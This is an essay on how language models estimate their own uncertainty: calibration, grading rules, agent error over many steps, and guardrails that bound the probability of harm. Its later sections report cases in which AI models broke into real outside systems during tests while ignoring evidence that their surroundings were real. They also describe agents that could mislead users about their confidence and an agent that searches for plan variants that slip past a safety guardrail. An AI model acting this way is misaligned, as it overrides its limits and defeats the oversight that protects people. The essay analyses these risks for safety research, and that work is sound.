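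*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events. The probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the model stated 93%, it was right only 70% of the time. The two signals ranked right and wrong answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so a simple rescaling of the stated percentages, fitted on the same labelled answers as the probe, might have removed most of the difference in calibration. The probe's lower calibration error therefore may not mean that the model contains better information than it reports.

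Probes are more useful when they can separate answers that other methods can't. Phillips and colleagues found that probe scores varied widely among answers with zero semantic entropy, and that the wrong answers were often scored as riskier. Neither method was always better, and combining them usually beat using either alone. Probes are weaker under distribution shift. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a similar classifier did worse on questions that differed from its training questions, which is where a warning is most useful.

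| Signal | What it needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | About ten answers to each question | Wrong answers that the model repeats |
| Stated confidence | One more line of output | Nearly all errors in small models, and confident errors in larger ones |
| Probe | The model's activations and a set of labelled answers | Errors unlike those in its training set |

### Why models guess

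If a model contains some information about its own errors, developers could train it to say "I don't know" when an error is likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests discourage this. Their explanation of hallucination has two parts, one for each stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, including some facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday appears only once, little in the data distinguishes the right date from 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that has learned the distribution of the text well must get a minimum share of such facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

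Later training could teach the model to decline these questions. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

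If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess earns 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. Kalai and colleagues propose that every test should state a confidence target t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. A guess with probability p of being right is then worth making only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which means p > t

The deduction is 3 points for a target of 75% and 9 points for a target of 90%. This is a version of Chow's rule in which the exam specifies the penalties.

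The grading rule can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose both models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and each guess on the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. Model A abstains on all 40, and model B guesses.

| | Right | Wrong | Score without a penalty | Score if errors cost 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 68 | 32 | 68 | 36 |

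Experiments support the idea that training rewards affect how often models give wrong answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a training method that gives the same reward for an honest statement of uncertainty as for a right answer. With this reward, a model with 8 billion parameters abstained on 55.2% of questions about little-known facts, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from roughly three quarters to 27%, while right answers fell only to 18%. A model that always abstained would also earn the full reward, so other parts of the training must have kept it answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a smaller reward for abstaining, and also reports fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of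 performance.

New grading rules may not be enough, because public tests are only one influence on training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so training on their ratings also rewards bluffing. A model that estimates its own accuracy poorly would also apply any stated target badly. It might decline questions it could answer and bluff on others.

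Guessing is also sometimes the right policy. If a computer can check a mathematical proof or run tests on software, a failed attempt does little harm, and a model that tried only what it was 90% sure of would solve fewer problems. Kalai and colleagues want to add confidence targets even to a test of software repairs. This makes sense if programmers will use the repairs without checking them, but less so if an automatic check can reject the bad ones.

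### A test that penalises guessing

One widely used test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals to answer. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many right answers as wrong ones gets 0. When the test came out in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above 0.

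The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + refusals)

The denominator leaves out the right answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give a right answer, not the share of its answers that are false. The table gives the firm's figures for four leading models, from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

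| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The spread suggests that a model can be powerful without guessing frequently. It also shows that the problem persisted after Kalai's team diagnosed it, even at OpenAI, which makes GPT-6.2 Astra and employed most of the team.

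A model can have a low rate because it knows little but often declines to answer. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 1% for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Two models with different rates can also give the same number of wrong answers. If one model answers 60% of questions correctly and 20% incorrectly, and declines the other 20%, its rate is 20/40, or 50%, and its main score is 40. If another answers 20% correctly and 20% incorrectly, and declines 60%, its rate is 20/80, or 25%, and its main score is 0.

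The firm now includes both accuracy and caution in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0 gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating, according to Raschka in *aa intelligence index*, and the other 85% comes from eight other tests. Suppose a model knows half the answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it gets 6 points for accuracy and none for caution. If it abstains instead, it gets 5 points for each, or 10 in total. Accuracy alone would have favoured guessing, so this is a small step towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed.

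### A hundred steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by searching the web, running programs or sending messages. Even a small error rate per step can make the whole task likely to fail. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, the agent succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it could fail at only about one step in 2,000.

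An agent that notices its mistakes can do much better. If it detects and repairs 90% of them, the effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of tasks. This is probably the greatest benefit uncertainty estimates could bring to agents. A warning halfway through a task lets the agent check its work or ask for help while the mistake is still easy to fix.

Real steps are not independent, so a good confidence estimate for each step does not give a good estimate for the whole task. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, prove this with a two-step example, and the effect is larger over 100 steps. Suppose that every step has a 1% chance of failure and the agent always states exactly that:

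- If all the failures fall in the same 1% of tasks, the agent completes 99% of tasks.
- If the steps are independent, it completes 37%.
- If every task contains exactly one failed step, it completes none.

The confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Developers therefore need to measure confidence in the task as a whole.

Lin and colleagues had agents answer 300 questions by looking up information, taking at most six steps per question. At each step, the agent stated the probability that its final answer would be right.

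| | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 65.7% | 71.7% |
| Calibration error over all steps | 0.125 | 0.248 |
| Average confidence minus success rate, early steps | −10 points | +25 points |
| Average confidence minus success rate, late steps | +29 points | +61 points |

The stronger model was more accurate but worse calibrated. Both became more overconfident as a task went on, though the last figure for Gemini rests on only 13 steps. This is probably because easy tasks finish early, so the late steps come mostly from tasks that are going badly. With Qwen, 77% of the tasks that took three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. An agent whose confidence stays constant will therefore become overconfident as the task continues.

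Averaging over all steps hid much of this for Qwen, because early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancelled out. Recalibrating Qwen's confidence reduced its overall calibration error to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. A simple alternative that used only the number of steps so far had a calibration error of 0.046, although it barely distinguished successful tasks from failures.

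Another experiment chained four questions together and multiplied the model's confidence in each answer. Errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the chain. If a model states 95% confidence in each answer but is right 80% of the time, multiplying gives 81% confidence in all four, while the true chance that all four are right is 41%. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts success from signals collected over the agent's whole run rather than multiplying confidences.

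These tasks were short, and Qwen2.5-32B dates from 2024. Lin and colleagues also tested open models on simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. They found that failures tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimated the success rate for the whole task. These numbers may not apply to agents that work for a whole day.

### When the agent should ask

Some uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the user's request rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge. In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give the example of asking when the first Harry Potter film came out, which depends on the country. A model that knew every release date could still give several different answers, which would make its semantic entropy high. The model could resolve this uncertainty by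 asking the user which country they mean, but more training would not help.

They argue that this undermines the division of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. The uncertainty looks irreducible while the agent has only the original question, because thinking longer cannot reveal which country the user means, but it becomes reducible once the agent can ask. They instead propose research on recognising that a request is incomplete, choosing which questions to ask, and explaining the remaining doubt in words. An answer such as "16 November 2001 in Britain, but later in some other countries" is more useful to a person than "60% confident".

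Incomplete requests are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of real Google searches were ambiguous. They also cite a test in which the best model recognised ambiguous questions only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That model was a version of GPT-3.5, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

They concede that numbers are still better when another program has to act on the estimate, because a program can compare a number with a threshold. They also concede that for routine conversations, such as filling in a form, a model may learn which questions to ask by imitating past examples. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) agrees that earlier methods neglect both the uncertainty that users introduce and the agent's ability to reduce it.

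Asking also has a downside, so Chow's rule applies here. If deleting the wrong file is 100 times as bad as interrupting the user, an agent should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure which file the user means. An overconfident agent would ask too rarely, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that late in a task this is more likely than asking too often.

### Misjudged surroundings or bad conduct?

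An agent can have good estimates and still do harm, like the cleaning robot that switches off its cameras. An agent with a harmful goal could use an accurate forecast of whether anyone will notice. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch models that mislead users in pursuit of a reward. Stated confidence is no safer, since an agent that misleads people about its actions could also mislead them about its confidence.

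Incidents at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how hard it can be to separate poor estimates from poor conduct. Between July and September 2026, the company disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

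Suppose an agent is unsure whether its surroundings are real. If continuing would do 100 units of harm in the real world, and stopping to ask would do 1 unit of harm either way, the agent should stop when the probability that its surroundings are real is above 1%.

Suppose the agent starts with q, its probability that the situation is real, at 0.1% because the testers have said that everything is simulated. It can then reasonably continue. If it later sees evidence that is 50 times as likely in the real world as in a simulation, the odds rise from about 1:1,000 to 50:1,000. This raises q to about 4.8%, and the agent should stop.

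If the agent continues, there are at least two explanations. It may have kept q near 0.1% despite the evidence, or it may have raised q to 4.8% and continued anyway. Better uncertainty estimation could correct only the first error. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary questions, where a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does.

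Anthropic's wording suggests both poor estimation ("discounted") and poor conduct ("recklessly"). The two can be hard to tell apart even in principle, because an agent trained to finish its tasks may learn to dismiss any evidence that would require it to stop. The testers also contributed by giving the models false information. But conduct probably played a large part, because the agent did not need an accurate value of q to recognise that a mistake would be far worse than asking a question.

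Developers could test this by running the same task in a sealed environment, varying the amount of evidence that it is real, and recording the agent's stated q and its actions. If q stays low as the evidence grows, the problem lies in the estimates. If q rises and the agent continues anyway, better estimates won't solve the problem.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a predictor, separate from the agent, that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if this probability is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, extends the idea to a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, and could act as a guardrail for agents that have goals.

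The predictor assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It then searches for the most alarming theory that is still plausible rather than relying on the average over theories, because a theory that predicts disaster may have too little weight to affect the average.

The mathematical guarantee, in simplified form, is as follows. Let π be the probability that the predictor gave to the true theory at the start. Unlucky data can make the true theory look less likely, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ × π is at most δ. If the predictor keeps every theory above that level, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among them, and

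true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps

This applies to the agent that may or may not be in a simulation. Suppose the predictor initially assigns a probability of 0.1% to the theory that the surroundings are real. If they are real, the action has a 90% chance of causing harm, while in a simulation it causes none. With δ at 5%, the predictor keeps every theory whose probability is above 0.05 × 0.1% = 0.005%.

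| | Average probability of harm | Cautious bound |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.09% | 90% |
| After the evidence | 4.3% | 90% |

A guardrail that used the average, with a limit of 1%, would allow the action at first and block it once the evidence appeared. The cautious bound blocks it from the beginning. This would have prevented the harm even if the agent had ignored the evidence, but it would also block the same action in a genuine simulation. To lift the block, the testers would need evidence at least 20 times as likely in a simulation as in the real world, such as a direct check that the network is disconnected. That seems reasonable to require before a cybersecurity test, but requiring it before every email would make the guardrail useless.

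The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. The true theory, or something equivalent to it, must be among those considered and must not start with a negligible probability. The predictor must calculate the probabilities correctly, which nobody can do exactly for a large neural network. And someone must have defined harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues present the practical versions of these problems as open research questions.

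Critics doubt that these problems can be solved in time, or at all. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson criticised a related family of proposals that Bengio had also supported, arguing that guarantees about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. A bound on harm has the same weakness, because it covers only what the theories describe. If all of a predictor's theories wrongly assumed that the network was disconnected, the predictor would report a harm probability of zero without making any mathematical error.

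In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argued that systems which only give information will lose out to agents in economic competition, because agents are more useful and can learn better by acting. Using the predictor as a guardrail partly answers this argument, since companies could keep their agents, though they would still have to accept the delays and refusals.

An agent can also search for plans that the guardrail will approve. Suppose an approximate predictor wrongly approves 1 dangerous plan in 1,000. That may be tolerable if the agent proposes one plan and stops when it is rejected. But if the agent generates 10,000 dangerous variations, about ten will pass, and it needs only one. A developer would therefore have to limit repeated attempts and measure the predictor's error rate on plans an agent has chosen to get past it, since that rate is likely to be higher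 than on ordinary plans.
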